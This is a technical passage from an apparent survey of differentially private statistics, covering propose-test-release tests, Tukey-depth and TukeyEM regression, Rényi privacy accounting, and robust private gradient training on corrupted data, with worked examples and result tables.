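The need for at least d records looks unavoidable when error is measured in Mahalanobis distance. *Dimension-Free Private Mean Estimation is Impossible Without the Covariance* (2026) proves that no private algorithm can control this error with fewer than d records and an unknown covariance. The proof uses data that lie on a flat sheet with a random tilt, where any estimate off the sheet has infinite error. The ordinary sample mean always lies on the sheet. But fewer than d records do not determine the tilt, so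 an algorithm can only be sure its estimate is on the sheet by staying within the span of the records, and changing one record moves that span. *Dimension-free Private Mean Estimation for Anisotropic Distributions* (2024) measures error in ordinary distance instead, which lets it handle more variables than records.

The main drawback of the 2021 mechanism is its running time, which is exponential in d. Even finding the exact depth of one point is NP-hard when d is not fixed. The accuracy result also assumes normal data. On a skewed distribution, the deepest point is a kind of median, which may be far from the mean.

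### High-dimensional Propose-Test-Release

Liu, Kong and Oh (2021) generalized the same plan in *Differential privacy and robust statistics in high dimensions*. Their method, High-dimensional Propose-Test-Release (HPTR), replaces depth with a score that estimates the error directly, so it works for more distributions and problems.

For a mean, the score of a candidate m is based on the Mahalanobis distance, which compares m with the true mean μ in one direction at a time. In each direction, Liu and colleagues replace the unknown mean with a trimmed mean of the data, and the unknown standard deviation with another robust estimate. The score is the largest error of m in any direction, so lower scores are better.

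One record has little effect on this score if the data are resilient, meaning that no sizeable subset has an unusual mean. More exactly, for a share *a* and a bound ρ, every subset with at least *a*·n records has a mean within ρ/*a* of the overall mean in every direction.

To see why this helps, suppose we draw 1,000 values from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and discard the top and bottom 50. The top 50 average about 2.06 above the mean. The smallest of them is no larger than that average, so none of the remaining values is more than about 2.06 above the mean. The same argument applies at the bottom, so the remaining 900 values span at most about 4.12. Replacing one record can then move their average by at most 4.12/900, or about 0.005, however extreme the new value is.

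With light-tailed data, changing one record changes the score by order 1/n. A score built from robust estimates of the whole d-dimensional mean would change by order √d/n, which is ten times as much for 100 variables. This difference is the main reason for working in one direction at a time.

The bound holds only for resilient data and for candidates that are not too far from the centre, so HPTR checks before it relies on it:

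1. **Propose.** Choose a bound Δ on how far one record can move the score, and a limit τ on the scores of the candidates. Both come from the assumed type of distribution and the target error, not from the data.
2. **Test.** Count the records that must change before the sampler in step 3 stops being (ε/2, δ/2)-differentially private. Add Laplace noise of scale 2/ε, and return ⊥ if the result is below (2/ε)·ln(2/δ), which is 29 for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶.
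3. **Release.** Draw a candidate with a score of at most τ, with probability density proportional to e^(−ε·score/(4Δ)).

The whole procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private on any data, resilient or not.

Liu and colleagues apply the recipe to means, linear regression, covariance matrices and the direction in which the data vary most. For light-tailed data and δ of around e^(−d), they need about d/α² + d/(αε) records for all of these except the covariance of normal data, where d² replaces d. Up to logarithmic factors, these figures match or nearly match the known lower bounds on sample size. For regression, this is a large advance on Dwork and Lei's 2009 methods, which they proved would eventually converge, without saying how many records that would take.

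Estimating a mean privately takes more samples when the data have heavier tails. If only the first four moments are bounded, the privacy term in the sample size becomes d/(εα^(4/3)). At α = 0.1, this term is about twice as large as for light tails, and no private algorithm can improve on it by more than a logarithmic factor.

HPTR is impractical because its test has to search the datasets near the real one and its release step has to search every direction. Liu and colleagues accept this because they want to know how many records privacy requires, regardless of computing time.

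### TukeyEM

Amin and colleagues, at Google, wanted a private regression that people could actually run, without having to supply limits on their data. Their algorithm, TukeyEM, makes Brown and colleagues' mechanism fast by simplifying the definition of depth:

1. Split the records at random into m groups, and fit an ordinary regression to each. Each fit gives a list of d coefficients, which is one point in d-dimensional space.
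2. Compute the volumes of the depth regions for these m points.
3. Use the volumes to test whether the points are far enough from an unsafe set.
4. If the test passes, draw a point with depth of at least m/4 and publish it as the regression.

Changing one record changes one group's fit, and so moves one of the m points.

The approximate depth uses only cuts at right angles to an axis, which for the six records above are vertical and horizontal lines. The point (3, 5), which lies outside the triangle, now has depth 2, because two records are at or to the left of it and two are at or above it. Using only these cuts leaves out correlations between coefficients, which can reduce accuracy but not privacy.

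In return, every depth region is a box. The region with depth of at least 2 runs from the second-lowest value to the second-highest on each axis. Here that is from 3 to 6 on one axis and from 3 to 5 on the other, which gives an area of 6. The region with depth of at least 1 has an area of 36. The algorithm can find all the volumes just by sorting the values of each coefficient and multiplying lengths.

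The stability score is the largest k that satisfies the volume condition for some g, with t = m/4 and a slightly stricter limit on the right-hand side. It never overstates the distance to an unsafe set, and it changes by at most one between neighbours. Moving one point changes every depth by at most 1, so V_j for the new points lies between V_(j+1) and V_(j−1) for the old ones. Therefore, if k and g satisfy the condition before the change, k − 1 and g satisfy it afterwards.

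The chance of passing the test depends heavily on the number of models. Suppose ε = ln 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵, with half of ε used for the test. The threshold is then 19.7, and a score of 27 gives a 99% chance of passing. With 10 coefficients and 1,000 models whose coefficients are normally distributed, k = 27 and g = 100 easily satisfy the condition. With 25 coefficients, no g works for k = 27 with 1,000 models, but 2,000 models are enough. Amin and colleagues also found, in synthetic data, that the number of models needed to pass rose with the number of variables. But if the number of records is fixed, using more models leaves fewer records for each, which makes the fits worse.

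To draw the final point, TukeyEM first picks a depth i with probability proportional to the volume at exactly that depth times e^(εi/2), where ε is the release step's share of the privacy budget. It then picks a point uniformly at that depth. The office should keep the 2 in the exponent, as Amin and colleagues' pseudocode does. Their text drops it on the grounds that adding a point can only raise depths, but a new record moves an existing point instead of adding one, so some depths can fall. The running time is of order d²n + dm·ln m, and each run took under a second.

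### How well TukeyEM works

Amin and colleagues compared TukeyEM with two other private methods on eight datasets, with ε = ln 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵. AdaSSP adds noise to the sums of products used to calculate a regression. DP-SGD fits the model in many small, noisy steps. The table gives the median R², the share of the variation in the outcome the model explains. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value means worse than that.

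| Dataset | Records | Variables | No privacy | TukeyEM | AdaSSP | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 22,000 | 11 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.997 |
| California house prices | 20,433 | 9 | 0.637 | 0.099 | −1.285 | 0.085 |
| Diamond prices | 53,940 | 10 | 0.907 | 0.307 | 0.216 | 0.828 |
| Traffic | 7,909 | 3 | 0.966 | 0.965 | 0.944 | 0.938 |
| Basketball scores | 21,613 | 6 | 0.621 | 0.618 | 0.018 | 0.531 |
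| Beijing house prices | 159,375 | 25 | 0.702 | 0.698 | 0.209 | 0.475 |
| New York refuse | 18,810 | 8 | 0.542 | 0.534 | 0.119 | 0.215 |
| Baseball scores | 140,657 | 11 | 0.722 | 0.721 | 0.519 | 0.718 |

On six of the eight datasets, TukeyEM came within 0.01 of the non-private regression. The competing methods also used settings chosen by looking at the private data, which would not be possible in a real deployment. AdaSSP received the true bounds of the data, and DP-SGD used the best of 2,184 combinations of settings.

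TukeyEM also benefited from tuning that was not private. For each dataset, Amin and colleagues tried 250, 500 and so on up to 2,000 models, and used the smallest number at which every test passed, so the table contains no failures by design. They found that 1,000 models usually gave nearly the best accuracy, and suggest the method for datasets with at least about 1,000 records per variable. They also removed one extreme record from the Beijing data because no private method reached a positive R² with it included.

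TukeyEM did badly on the California and diamond datasets, even though both meet the rule of 1,000 records per variable. Passing the test means that the sampler protects privacy, but the models may still differ too much to be useful.

### A test that needs fewer models

*Better Private Linear Regression Through Better Private Feature Selection* (Dick, Gillenwater and Joseph, 2023) made the test easier to pass. The original volume condition counts only the points in one inner box and treats them all as if they were no deeper than its edge. The new condition adds up the weights of all the points in a larger region, each at its own depth. This total is never smaller than the old one, so the score is never lower, and the score still changes by at most one between neighbouring datasets.

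Even so, TukeyEM achieved a positive median R² on only one of the 25 datasets in a broader collection, again with ε = ln 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵. On the ten datasets with fewer than 600 records per variable, and only on those, the result was minus infinity, presumably because the test failed.

On the remaining 14, TukeyEM gave an answer, but a bad one, with R² as low as −1.4 × 10¹⁵. The number of models probably explains much of this. Dick and colleagues used a small part of the budget to estimate the number of records, then set the number of models by dividing that estimate by the number of variables. Each model therefore had only about as many records as coefficients, and such fits can be very inaccurate.

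The main remedy was to reduce the number of variables first. A private step picks five variables whose values order the records much as the outcome does, while avoiding variables that duplicate one another. With this step, TukeyEM reached a positive R² on 14 of the 25 datasets, and only one dataset still had an R² of minus infinity.

### Faster algorithms for means

TukeyEM is fast because it does not compute exact Tukey depth, but as a result it loses the guarantee that its error adapts to the shape of the data. The fast algorithms that keep this guarantee are based on a different estimator in Brown and colleagues' 2021 paper. That estimator publishes the sample mean plus normal noise whose covariance is proportional to the sample covariance.

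On its own, this isn't private. If each patient's readings were the same in both arms, the noise would keep the published point on the line where the readings are equal. One patient with different readings would move the point off the line with probability 1. The estimator therefore tests whether the data are close to a "good" dataset, one with no extreme outliers relative to its own covariance. Here the test passes when the distance is small. If it passes, the estimator replaces the data with the nearest good dataset before adding noise. Finding that dataset takes exponential time. Two neighbouring datasets can also have quite different replacements, which raises the private term to about d/(αε²).

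Brown, Hopkins and Smith (2023), in *Fast, Sample-Efficient, Affine-Invariant Private Mean and Covariance Estimation for Subgaussian Distributions*, solved both problems by removing outliers gradually. For a given outlier limit, a simple procedure finds the largest set of records in which none is an outlier relative to the set's own covariance. Removing one record shrinks the covariance slightly, which can turn other records into outliers, but they all stay within a limit e^ε times as large. The algorithm therefore repeats the procedure for a series of limits, each e^ε times the last. It computes a score from how many records the procedure removed at the lower limits. It then averages weights from the sets at the higher limits, so that no single record can change them much, and uses them to estimate the mean and covariance.

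Replacing one record changes the score by at most 2. If the noisy score is too high, the algorithm returns nothing. On well-behaved data it removes no records, so the answer is the ordinary mean plus a little noise in the right shape. It needs about

d/α² + d√(ln(1/δ))/(αε) + d·ln(1/δ)/ε

records, and with many variables the running time is mostly the time it takes to compute a covariance matrix. Duchi, Haque and Kuditipudi (2023), in *A Fast Algorithm for Adaptive Private Mean Estimation*, reached similar results independently, in time of order nd².

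### Faster algorithms for regression

*Insufficient Statistics Perturbation* (Brown, Hayase and colleagues, 2024) extended the gradual removal of outliers to regression. A record can strongly influence a regression because its outcome is far from the prediction or because its explanatory values are unusual (high leverage). The algorithm filters for both, computes a score for each, and applies a propose-test-release test to the larger score. If the test passes, it publishes a weighted regression with noise. The algorithm takes little longer than an ordinary regression and needs nearly the same number of records as HPTR, apart from an extra term of order d·ln²(1/δ)/ε².

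The constants in these results are very large. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the regression algorithm fails immediately unless the office sets the limit on leverage below about 1/18,000. The average leverage is always d/n, so a dataset needs at least 18,000 records per coefficient to meet that limit. The noise variance also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the leverage limit, and keeping this factor below e requires about 15 million records per coefficient. TukeyEM has no comparable accuracy guarantee, but it worked on six real or synthetic datasets with a few thousand records per variable.

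### Exact depth in practice

Brown and Zakynthinou (2025), in *Tukey Depth Mechanisms for Practical Private Mean Estimation*, likewise point out that the 2023 algorithms for means perform poorly on small samples because of their constants. They returned to the original depth mechanism and implemented it for the first time. They cut the running time to n raised to a power of order d² by building on TukeyEM's method of measuring the distance to an unsafe dataset. This is still far too slow for many variables, and they tested it with two, three and four. A faster version measures depth along k random directions and takes time of order n·k^d.

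Their implementation keeps the test and can still return no answer. They also implemented the version that samples from a fixed box. This version always returns an answer and satisfies pure differential privacy, but the office must know a box that contains the data, and a larger box makes the answer somewhat less accurate.

*Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time* (2025) gives polynomial-time algorithms for regression and for estimating means with unknown covariance, under both pure and approximate differential privacy. The mean algorithms need close to the smallest possible number of records, even if someone has corrupted a small share of the data. The pure version cannot use propose-test-release, which needs a positive δ. Its running time instead depends on the logarithms of limits that the office supplies in advance, so the office can set very loose limits.

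## Repeated tests and training on corrupted data

The algorithms for means and regressions run only a few tests each, but training a neural network uses the data thousands of times. Each step of stochastic gradient descent takes a random batch of records and computes a gradient for each one, a list of numbers that gives the change in the model's parameters that would fit that record better. It then adds up the gradients and moves the parameters by a small multiple of the sum.

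An office can protect the records by clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than R to length R, and then adding Gaussian noise to each sum. This method is DP-SGD, one of those compared with TukeyEM. If some records may be corrupted, the office can also leave out the longest gradients. The sum of the remaining gradients often has low local sensitivity, so a stability test could allow less noise, but the office would have to run the test at every step.

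Suppose there are 10,000 steps and each gets ε = 0.01, half for the test and half for the release. Basic composition puts the total ε at 100. Advanced composition gives a much better figure. Dwork and Rothblum (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, prove that k steps, each (ε, δ′)-differentially private, together have privacy parameters

√(2k ln(1/δ)) · ε + kε(e^ε − 1)/2 and kδ′ + δ,

for any positive δ. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the total ε is about 5.8.

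The δ′ values of the tests still add up in full, however. To keep their sum at 10⁻⁶, each test needs δ′ = 10⁻¹⁰, which with ε = 0.005 gives a threshold of about 4,466 records. A batch of 256 records is far too small to reach it. Random batches ease the problem, as explained below, but the office also needs a better way to add up the privacy losses.

### Rényi differential privacy

The privacy loss of an outcome is the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities on two neighbouring datasets. An (ε, δ) guarantee describes this loss with only two numbers, so composition theorems have to assume the worst about everything else. Rényi differential privacy, which Ilya Mironov introduced in 2017, keeps more information by averaging over outcomes. For an order α greater than 1, an algorithm M is (α, r)-Rényi differentially private if, for all neighbouring x and y,

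(1/(α − 1)) · ln E[ (Pr[M(x) = o] / Pr[M(y) = o])^α ] ≤ r,

where the average is over outcomes o of M(y), and densities replace probabilities for continuous outputs. A higher order gives more weight to the outcomes with the largest ratios. As α grows without limit, the definition approaches pure differential privacy.

The values of r at a given order add up. For two independent releases, the ratio for a pair of outcomes is the product of the two ratios. The average of this product is the product of the averages, and taking the logarithm turns it into a sum. The values also add up when the analyst chooses each algorithm after seeing earlier outputs. According to *Laplace Transform Interpretation of Differential Privacy* (2024), no other privacy notion of this kind has an adaptive composition theorem that is exact down to the constants.

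At the end, the office converts the total back. As *Differentially Private E-Values* (2025) explains, (α, r)-Rényi differential privacy implies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

ε = r + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).

The office can try many orders and report the lowest ε.

Suppose a query with global sensitivity 1 is released 1,000 times, each time with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 100. Each release adds α/(2 · 100²) to the Rényi privacy loss at order α. For δ = 10⁻⁶, the order that gives the smallest ε is about 17.6. At that order, the releases add up to 0.88 and converting to an (ε, δ) guarantee adds 0.83, for a total ε of 1.7. Starting from the usual (ε, δ) guarantee for each release, basic composition gives a total ε of about 65 and advanced composition about 13.

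### When a wrong pass reveals without limit

Dwork and Rothblum's concentrated differential privacy, introduced a year earlier, also describes the whole distribution of the privacy loss. It requires the loss to have a mean of at most μ and to exceed that mean by t·τ with probability at most e^(−t²/2). After k steps, μ and τ become kμ and √k·τ. A single step may have a fairly large loss, as long as the total is very unlikely to be far above its mean.

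This definition has no δ to allow for a small probability of severe privacy failure. Dwork and Rothblum point out that it rules out every algorithm with some probability of infinite privacy loss, including "many (but not all!)" propose-test-release algorithms. The test can wrongly pass an unsafe dataset, and the release may then cause unlimited privacy loss.

The distinction depends on the release step. If an office releases the winner of a vote exactly, an unsafe dataset can produce a name that its neighbour cannot. The ratio of that name's probabilities on the two datasets is then infinite, and so is the Rényi privacy loss at every order, however small the chance of a wrong pass. For the median with incomes capped at 1000, a wrong pass had an effective ε of 10 in the earlier example, which gives a finite, though large, bound on the concentrated or Rényi privacy loss. Without the cap, no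 finite bound would cover every pair of neighbouring datasets.

### A Rényi bound for propose-test-release

Wang and colleagues derived the first Rényi bound for propose-test-release in 2022. They assume that the query has bounded global sensitivity, and when the test fails, they add more noise instead of returning ⊥. They define neighbours by addition and removal, but their proof also works for replacement if the office measures both sensitivities under replacement.

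The query is rescaled so that its global sensitivity is 1 and β is less than 1. The test adds Laplace noise of scale b to the stability score and uses the threshold b · ln(1/(2δ₀)), so an unsafe dataset passes with probability δ₀. The algorithm then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₁ if the test fails and σ₂ = βσ₁ if it passes. It may also use a different query in each case, such as an ordinary sum after a failure and a trimmed sum after a pass.

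The proof has the same two cases as the basic privacy proof. If the answers of two neighbours differ by at most β, the noise suits them after either result, and the release costs α/(2σ₁²). The test adds the Rényi cost of Laplace noise,

L(α) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln[ (α/(2α − 1)) · e^((α−1)/b) + ((α − 1)/(2α − 1)) · e^(−α/b) ].

If the answers differ by more than β, both scores are 0 and the test itself adds no privacy loss. With probability 1 − δ₀ the test fails, and the release adds a loss of α/(2σ₁²). With probability δ₀ the test wrongly passes, and the release adds a loss of up to α/(2σ₂²), which is 1/β² times as large. The definition averages over outcomes, so the larger loss counts only in proportion to its probability.

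The algorithm's Rényi cost is at most the larger of two terms:

- (1/(α − 1)) · ln[ (1 − δ₀) · e^((α−1)α/(2σ₁²)) + δ₀ · e^((α−1)α/(2σ₂²)) ]
- α/(2σ₁²) + L(α)

For example, let σ₁ = 10, β = 0.1, b = 10 and δ₀ = 10⁻⁶. At order 5, a release has a privacy loss of 0.025 after a failed test and 2.5 after a wrong pass. The average in the first term is 0.030. The second term is larger, at 0.048, so the wrong pass does not affect the bound.

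But the bound averages exponentials, so the averaging stops helping at higher orders. At order 6, the first term jumps to 0.30, while the second is still 0.06. This limits the office to orders up to about 5, and converting back with δ = 10⁻⁶ adds at least 3.5 to ε. Lowering δ₀ to 10⁻²⁰ makes orders up to 10 usable, but it raises the threshold from 131 records to 454. The bound works best when β is not far below the global sensitivity.

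Wang and colleagues compared their Rényi bound with a direct (ε, δ) analysis of a single run. The direct analysis is tighter when δ₀ is far below the target δ, because converting from Rényi privacy to (ε, δ) loses some tightness, but the Rényi bound is tighter when δ₀ is close to δ. Setting δ₀ close to δ also lowers the test's threshold, so the test is more likely to pass.

Two formulas in the paper's direct analysis are wrong. The paper gives the privacy loss of the Laplace test as e^(1/b) instead of the standard 1/b. For the Gaussian test, it multiplies by σ instead of dividing, where the standard value is √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/σ. With σ = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the standard formula gives 0.53, while the printed one gives 53 and wrongly implies that more noise weakens privacy. The paper's formulas for Rényi privacy loss have the correct form.

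The bound covers an algorithm that publishes the noisy score along with the answer. Hiding the score cannot harm privacy, but Wang and colleagues tried and failed to find a better bound for that case. They also want the score to be public so users can tell whether the test is worth using.

### What random batches add

In Poisson subsampling, each record enters a batch independently with probability q. A person whose record is absent from a batch loses no privacy in that step, and outsiders don't know which batches include the record. For pure differential privacy with additions and removals, sampling reduces a step's ε to ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)). With q = 0.01, an ε of 1 falls to about 0.017.

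General formulas exist for the Rényi cost of any algorithm on a random batch, but Wang and colleagues derived a tighter one for propose-test-release. The cost is at most ln(max(B₀, B₁, B₂))/(α − 1). The first quantity covers unsafe pairs:

B₀ = 1 + 2q²α(α − 1) · ((1 − δ₀)/σ₁² + δ₀/σ₂²).

The second covers pairs whose answers differ by at most β:

B₁ = R(α) + (2α(α − 1)/σ₁²) · [R(α) − 2(1 − q) · R(α − 1) + (1 − q)² · R(α − 2)].

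Here R(α) is the average from the Rényi definition for the noisy score alone. It compares Laplace noise centred at 0 with a mixture in which the centre moves to 1 with probability q. The third quantity, B₂, has the same form as B₁ with the two datasets exchanged. It is needed because sampling makes the privacy loss differ between the two directions. The paper's main text omits the division by σ₁² in B₁ and B₂, but the full theorem in its appendix includes it.

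The factor q² greatly reduces the privacy loss. With σ₁ = 10, σ₂ = 4, b = 10, δ₀ = 10⁻⁶ and q = 0.01, the privacy loss per step at order 5 falls from 0.048 to about 0.000013. Over ten thousand steps, the total at that order is then about 0.13 instead of about 480.

### Trimming the longest gradients

A few bad gradients can ruin training. They may come from mislabelled records, damaged images, faulty hardware or an attacker. Researchers call such arbitrary corruption Byzantine failure. One defence is the trimmed sum, which drops the F gradients with the largest norms in the batch and adds up the rest.

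Testing would be pointless for the ordinary sum, because adding a gradient of length R always changes it by R, so its local sensitivity is as high as its global sensitivity on every dataset. A very long new gradient affects the trimmed sum less, because it is itself trimmed and only returns the shortest of the previously trimmed gradients to the sum.

Let a batch have m gradients in order of length, with g₁ the shortest and gₘ the longest. The local sensitivity of the trimmed sum is then the length of gₘ₋F₊₁. To raise it as far as possible with r changes, one adds r gradients of the maximum length. Each addition pushes one more of the original gradients into the sum, so Wang and colleagues find that the highest local sensitivity after r additions or removals is

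- the length of gₘ₋F₊₁₊ᵣ, if r is at most F − 1
- the global sensitivity, if r is F or more.

The stability score is the first r at which this exceeds β. It equals F minus the number of gradients longer than β, or 0 if that is negative, so the office can compute it by counting the long gradients once. With replacement neighbours, one change can remove a gradient from the sum and add another, so the noise would have to double.

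Suppose a batch has 256 gradients, with F = 64, R = 1 and β = 0.5. The experiments below use b = 1 and δ₀ = 10⁻⁸, which give a threshold of 17.7. If 40 gradients are longer than 0.5, the score is 24 and the test passes 99.9% of the time. If 50 are longer, the score is 14 and it passes 1.2% of the time.

After a failure, the algorithm adds up all the gradients, including any corrupted ones. Wang and colleagues chose this because honest gradients can also be long, especially those of records that the model still misclassifies, and the model needs them to improve. But corrupted gradients can also cause the failure. If 20% of the 256 gradients are corrupted and clipping leaves them at length 1, the score with F = 64 is at most 13, so the algorithm will nearly always include them, though clipping limits the harm each one can do.

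The office can adjust F between steps without further privacy loss, because the adjustment uses only the published noisy score. A higher F raises the next score, so it makes sense to increase F after a failure and decrease it after a pass, as the pseudocode does. The paper's description of its experiments gives the opposite rule.

Wang and colleagues prove that, for smooth, strongly convex losses, the expected distance between the trained parameters and the best ones is bounded if fewer than half the gradients in each batch are corrupted. Their proof does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex, so the evidence for neural networks comes from experiments.

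The paper uses sums instead of means and remarks that the choice only rescales the step size. This is true for training, but the choice can also affect privacy. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows that dividing the noisy sum by the batch size can weaken the guarantee when neighbours differ by an addition or removal. The division makes the noise slightly smaller on the larger dataset, and an attacker can detect this by measuring the noise across many coordinates. In some cases, an attacker who misses half of the true participants would wrongly accuse fewer than 20% of non-participants, where the usual analysis implied more than 40%. Audits on small datasets found excess leakage in four implementations, three of which used Meta's Opacus library. When neighbours differ by a replacement, the number of records is public and does not change, so dividing by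 the expected batch size is post-processing and does not weaken the guarantee.

### Accuracy on corrupted images

Wang and colleagues tested the method in 2022 on three sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and handwritten letters (EMNIST). They trained a small neural network from scratch on each and averaged every result over five random seeds. For the corrupted runs, they changed 10% or 20% of the labels at random, or added strong random noise to the same share of the images or gradients.

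The baseline also uses trimmed sums, but with noise based on the global sensitivity and no test. In this table, each cell gives the baseline's accuracy in per cent, followed by that of propose-test-release:

| Corruption | MNIST, ε = 3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 7 | EMNIST, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.53 → 91.43 | 57.94 → 58.92 | 72.94 → 76.44 |
| 20% of labels | 91.33 → 92.70 | 49.69 → 50.95 | 70.03 → 72.62 |
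| 20% of images | 91.71 → 92.29 | 55.13 → 55.53 | 70.04 → 74.76 |
| 20% of gradients | 91.13 → 91.45 | 54.45 → 56.31 | 70.76 → 74.65 |

Propose-test-release did better in every cell, and also with 10% corruption and with a higher ε. With 20% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong and ε = 3, it raised the accuracy of ResNet18, a bigger network pretrained on public images, from 26.15% to 36.48%.

Less noise is only part of the explanation. On MNIST and EMNIST, the baseline's noise had a standard deviation of 0.7. The other method used some of its privacy budget on the test, which raised its noise to 1.1 when the test failed. When the test passed, the noise fell to 0.55, about a fifth less than the baseline's. The two methods also trim differently. The baseline always drops a quarter of the batch, while the other method adjusts F and keeps every gradient after a failed test.

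The baseline's results on MNIST suggest that this difference matters. Its accuracy was higher with 20% corruption than with none, and on clean data its accuracy fell from 87.53% to 81.31% when ε rose from 3 to 5. Wang and colleagues explain that trimming clean data removes the records most useful for training, and that the longer training allowed by a larger ε may make the model forget them.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues compare propose-test-release with ordinary DP-SGD, which trims nothing, on EMNIST. On clean data DP-SGD was more accurate, with 77.29% against 76.44% at ε = 2 and 83.06% against 81.02% at ε = 2.5, so an office that trusts its data would do better without the trimming and the test. Propose-test-release was more accurate in 11 of the 12 corrupted settings, by between 0.09 and 3.43 percentage points.

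The reported values of ε also need some caution, because the theorem for random batches, as stated, does not cover the runs on networks trained from scratch. The theorem requires both noise levels to be at least 4 times the global sensitivity, and those runs used 1.1 times or less.

### Medians of gradients, and training since 2025

Some robust training methods take the median of each coordinate of the gradients instead of a trimmed sum. Wang and colleagues say that propose-test-release does not work well with the median in many dimensions, because the median's global sensitivity is far greater than the mean's. If half the gradients in a batch equal some vector of length R and the other half equal its opposite, replacing one gradient can flip the median from one to the other, a distance of 2R, while the mean moves by at most 2R divided by the batch size. A small β is therefore a tiny fraction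 of the median's global sensitivity, and the contribution of a wrong pass to the Rényi bound becomes enormous.

*Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) avoids needing a test by choosing a query with low global sensitivity. In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, compute updates on their own data and a server combines them. The method protects a client's entire dataset rather than a single record. For each coordinate, the server drops the f highest and f lowest values and averages the rest. With n clients, replacing one honest client's update moves the result by an amount of order 1/n, as long as f is clearly below n/2, so even noise scaled to the worst case is small.

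The server reduces the sensitivity further by blending every client's update with the previous published average. If the old average has weight w, blending multiplies the differences between clients, and therefore the noise, by 1 − w. Reusing the old average adds no privacy loss because it is already private. Xiang and colleagues then add up the Rényi privacy losses over all the rounds.

They also prove a limit on what any such method can achieve. Part of the error is proportional to the share of corrupted clients and to how much the honest clients' data differ, and neither more training nor a larger ε can remove it. For strongly convex losses, their method matches the limit up to constants and a factor that depends on the shape of the loss.

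Their experiments used four kinds of attack on MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, with 250 of 1,000 clients corrupted. With privacy noise, the trimmed mean consistently beat the other robust methods. The coordinate-wise median did not reach meaningful accuracy in their framework, which fits the limitation reported in 2022.

The server in that method must be trustworthy. *Giskard* (2026) removes this requirement by using cryptography to combine the updates without revealing them, and adds noise only to the combined result. In a test on EMNIST with 11,850 clients, 24% of them corrupted, it reached 63.1% accuracy under one attack, compared with 16.0% and 10% for two methods in which clients added noise to their own updates. But these figures are for ε = 100, which gives almost no formal protection.

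Other recent work uses clipping to limit the influence of bad data. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) combines clipping with robust aggregation and averaging of past updates, under weaker assumptions than earlier analyses. For linear regression, *Adapting to noise tails in private linear regression* (2026) uses noisy, clipped gradient descent with the Huber loss, which limits the influence of a record whose outcome is far from the prediction. Extreme records stay in the calculation, so the office does not have to decide how many to trim.

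## Testing the privacy loss instead of the sensitivity

Most of the tests so far measure how much one record can change an answer. Some private algorithms do not add noise to an answer, so they have no useful sensitivity to measure. An office can instead test the privacy loss itself, which is how much changing one record of its own dataset can change the probabilities of the outputs. Brown and colleagues' 2021 test did this for one sampler, and Redberg and colleagues generalized the idea in 2023.

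### Where sensitivity falls short

Posterior sampling fits a regression by drawing the coefficients at random. If X holds the explanatory values and y the outcomes, it draws coefficients θ with probability density proportional to

exp( −γ · (‖y − Xθ‖² + λ‖θ‖²)/2 ).

Coefficients that fit the data well are more likely to be drawn, and a higher γ concentrates the draw around the best fit. The penalty λ favours small coefficients. The randomness of the draw protects privacy, so the office adds no further noise. To choose γ from a sensitivity, the office would need a limit on how far one record can move the best fit. Without a penalty, no such limit exists, because one record can change the slope by any amount when the explanatory values barely vary.

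In a noisy vote, the local sensitivity exists but leaves out part of what determines the privacy loss. Suppose 100 people choose between two options. An office adds Laplace noise of scale 2 to each count and publishes the option with the higher noisy count, which satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1. If the leader is g votes ahead, the other option wins with probability

(2 + g/2) / (4e^(g/2)).

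One switched vote cannot overturn a lead of 4 or 40, so the local sensitivity of the true winner is 0 in both cases, but the privacy losses are very different. With a lead of 4, the trailing option wins 13.5% of the time, and one switched vote can reduce this to 6.2%. That is a factor of 2.2, or an ε of 0.78. With a lead of 40, the trailing option wins about once in 90 million runs. This probability is below a δ of 10⁻⁶, so the loss is 0.

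The δ is essential here. Redberg and colleagues' formula for the privacy loss of a noisy vote allows no δ, and it multiplies ε by a logarithm where it should add the two. Under the correct formula, the loss rises towards its worst-case value as the lead grows, because one vote still changes the trailing option's tiny chance of winning by almost the same factor. This casts doubt on their finding that the new method did better on such a vote than both the noisy vote and the classic test.

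### The loss on one dataset

For a chosen δ, a mechanism M has data-dependent privacy loss ε(x) on a dataset x if, for every neighbour y and every set S of outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε(x) · Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same inequality holds with M(x) and M(y) swapped. As with local sensitivity, x stays fixed and only y varies.

For Laplace noise of scale b, the privacy loss at a dataset x is the local sensitivity LS(x) divided by b. If an office publishes the median of the 101 integers from 450 to 550 with noise of scale 20, the loss is 1/20 = 0.05. On a dataset where changing one record can change the median by 1000, the same noise gives a loss of 50. The largest loss over all datasets is the mechanism's ordinary ε.

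The office cannot simply publish the loss on its own data. Redberg and Wang (2021), in *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy*, show how much it can reveal, using the loss for one person and one published output. They define neighbours by adding or removing a record. Suppose an office adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 10 to a count of 40 and publishes 43.7. It then tells a woman who is not in the data that her loss from this output is 0.032. She knows that adding her would raise the count by 1, and the formula for Gaussian noise gives her two possible counts:

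43.7 − 0.5 ± 10² · 0.032 = 40 or 46.4.

Only 40 is a whole number, so she has recovered the exact count.

Redberg and Wang developed ways to publish such losses privately, but publishing them does not strengthen the mechanism's guarantee. If the data had been less favourable, the office would have run the same mechanism and reported a larger loss. To get a better guarantee, the office must be willing to withhold the output.

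### Generalized PTR

Redberg and colleagues' method, Generalized PTR, has three steps:

1. **Propose.** Choose the mechanism's parameters without looking at the data. These might be a noise scale, or the γ and λ of posterior sampling.
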